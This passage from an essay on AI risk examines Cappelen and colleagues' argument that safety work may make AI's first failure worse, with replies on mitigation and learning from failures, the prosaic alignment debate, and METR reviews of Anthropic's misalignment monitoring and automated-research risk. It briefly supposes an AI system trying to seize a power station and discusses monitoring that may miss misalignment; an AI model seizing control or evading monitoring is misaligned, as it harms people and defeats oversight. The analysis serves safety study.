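2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
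3. **Comparison.** Safety work makes AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not do the safety work. They offer it as a puzzle, hoping that people will examine their assumptions as they work out which premise is wrong. They suggest counting something as a failure only if it directly kills at least 10,000 people. They also say that the argument does not apply to every precaution. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

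The optimistic argument about bolder plans doesn't establish the first premise, because a failed plan is not always a safety failure. If a system tries to seize a power station and guards stop it before it does any damage, its plan has failed but there has been no safety failure. If a system that runs a power station makes a mistake and blacks out a city, its plan has failed and there has also been a safety failure.

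The argument can hold even if the climber might not fall with chalk. Suppose that without chalk she would certainly fall from 4 feet and suffer 1 unit of harm, while a fall from near the top would cause 100 units. If chalk gives her a 90% chance of reaching the top safely, her expected harm is still 10 units, so she is better off without it unless reaching the top is worth a lot to her. On harm alone, chalk is worth using only if it cuts her chance of falling to below 1%.

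#### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Optimists reject the first premise. They think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so a serious failure may never happen.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Safety measures can only become so reliable, because they depend on fallible people, rules and equipment. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the results will be worse the more powerful AI has become.

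These are serious obstacles, but they do not make failure certain. If the chance of a disaster is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is about 19%. If it stays at 10%, a disaster is almost certain within 50 years. If it falls more slowly, to half its initial value in the second year, a third in the third, and so on, a disaster is still certain eventually, though it may take an extremely long time. So the first premise depends on how quickly the yearly risk falls. Safety has to keep improving, though it doesn't have to be perfect in any particular year, and the three obstacles are reasons to think the improvement might stall.

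Optimists also have to account for failures becoming more damaging. A 19% chance of disaster could be worse than an early accident that was certain to happen, if the disaster would kill everyone.

#### Nets and handles

Another reply is mitigation, which targets the second premise by making failures less harmful, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, but doubt that it could cope with an AI catastrophe. Undoing widespread damage takes much more precision than causing it, and deaths are irreversible.

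They also argue that mitigation can change when failures happen. If it delays them, AI will be more powerful when they occur. Even if the average date stays the same, making the date less predictable can increase the expected damage. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before a failure, so that a failure in year 10 would do 100 units of damage. If the failure were instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage would be 125 units, because failing five years later adds more damage than failing five years earlier avoids.

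This is a reason to check how a measure affects the timing of failures, but it isn't a general objection to nets, because a net may reduce the damage by far more than the delay increases it. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a very good idea. The handles would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow a fall. A system that limits an AI agent's access and records every change might similarly let people give the agent harder work and still undo many of its mistakes.

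#### Learning from a fall

A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. One is that people can learn from failures how to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so considering many climbs doesn't change the conclusion. They add that people may not learn quickly enough to keep up with AI.

The first answer works only if the climbs don't affect one another. If investigators find out why one climber fell and fix the cause, the next climb is safer. Commercial aviation has become safer partly in this way. The second answer is stronger, given how long Anthropic took to find one of its own incidents.

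Learning can also count in favour of the climber argument, because people may learn as much from a small early failure as from a large one, with far less harm. In November 2026, AI researchers were debating this in relation to prosaic alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave well using methods similar to today's. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes the critics' view that this work speeds up the leading companies and makes a "warning shot" less likely. Without such a warning, people may not agree to pause AI research until it is too late.

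In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) disagrees with the critics. Halberstadt does not expect current methods to work on a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself, but thinks they may work long enough for AI to help find better ones. AI aligned only by such methods has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing too much harm. The chalk might get the climber to a ledge where she can find a rope. Halberstadt also doubts that companies would stop if this research did. They have so much money at stake that they would use shortcuts that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If so, withholding the chalk would not keep the climber near the ground, and the third premise would be false.

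Cappelen and colleagues discuss another case in which it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but saving the village is obviously still right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is unavoidable, and that smaller disasters might prompt people to prevent larger ones. Safety work could also bring the final disaster closer if AI that seems safe attracts more investment. That would be risk compensation by investors, and its size would depend on how much fear of accidents had been holding them back.

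### What limits the harm now

Current AI models seem to pose little risk of catastrophe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause one, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low as of July 2026, but they gave more weight to the limits of the models' capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

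Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

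For now, the optimists may be right that an AI model would probably fail at an extremely ambitious plan. But such a model is like the unsteady robot that never falls because it never takes the cliff path. The robot's safety record is little help in predicting what will happen when the path becomes worth taking. If the main protection is that models lack skill, each capability gain weakens it, and monitoring and alignment have to improve to compensate.

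Models may also be helping to remove this protection by speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of Anthropic's private data than the October review did. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. There may not be much time to respond. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own assessment that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.
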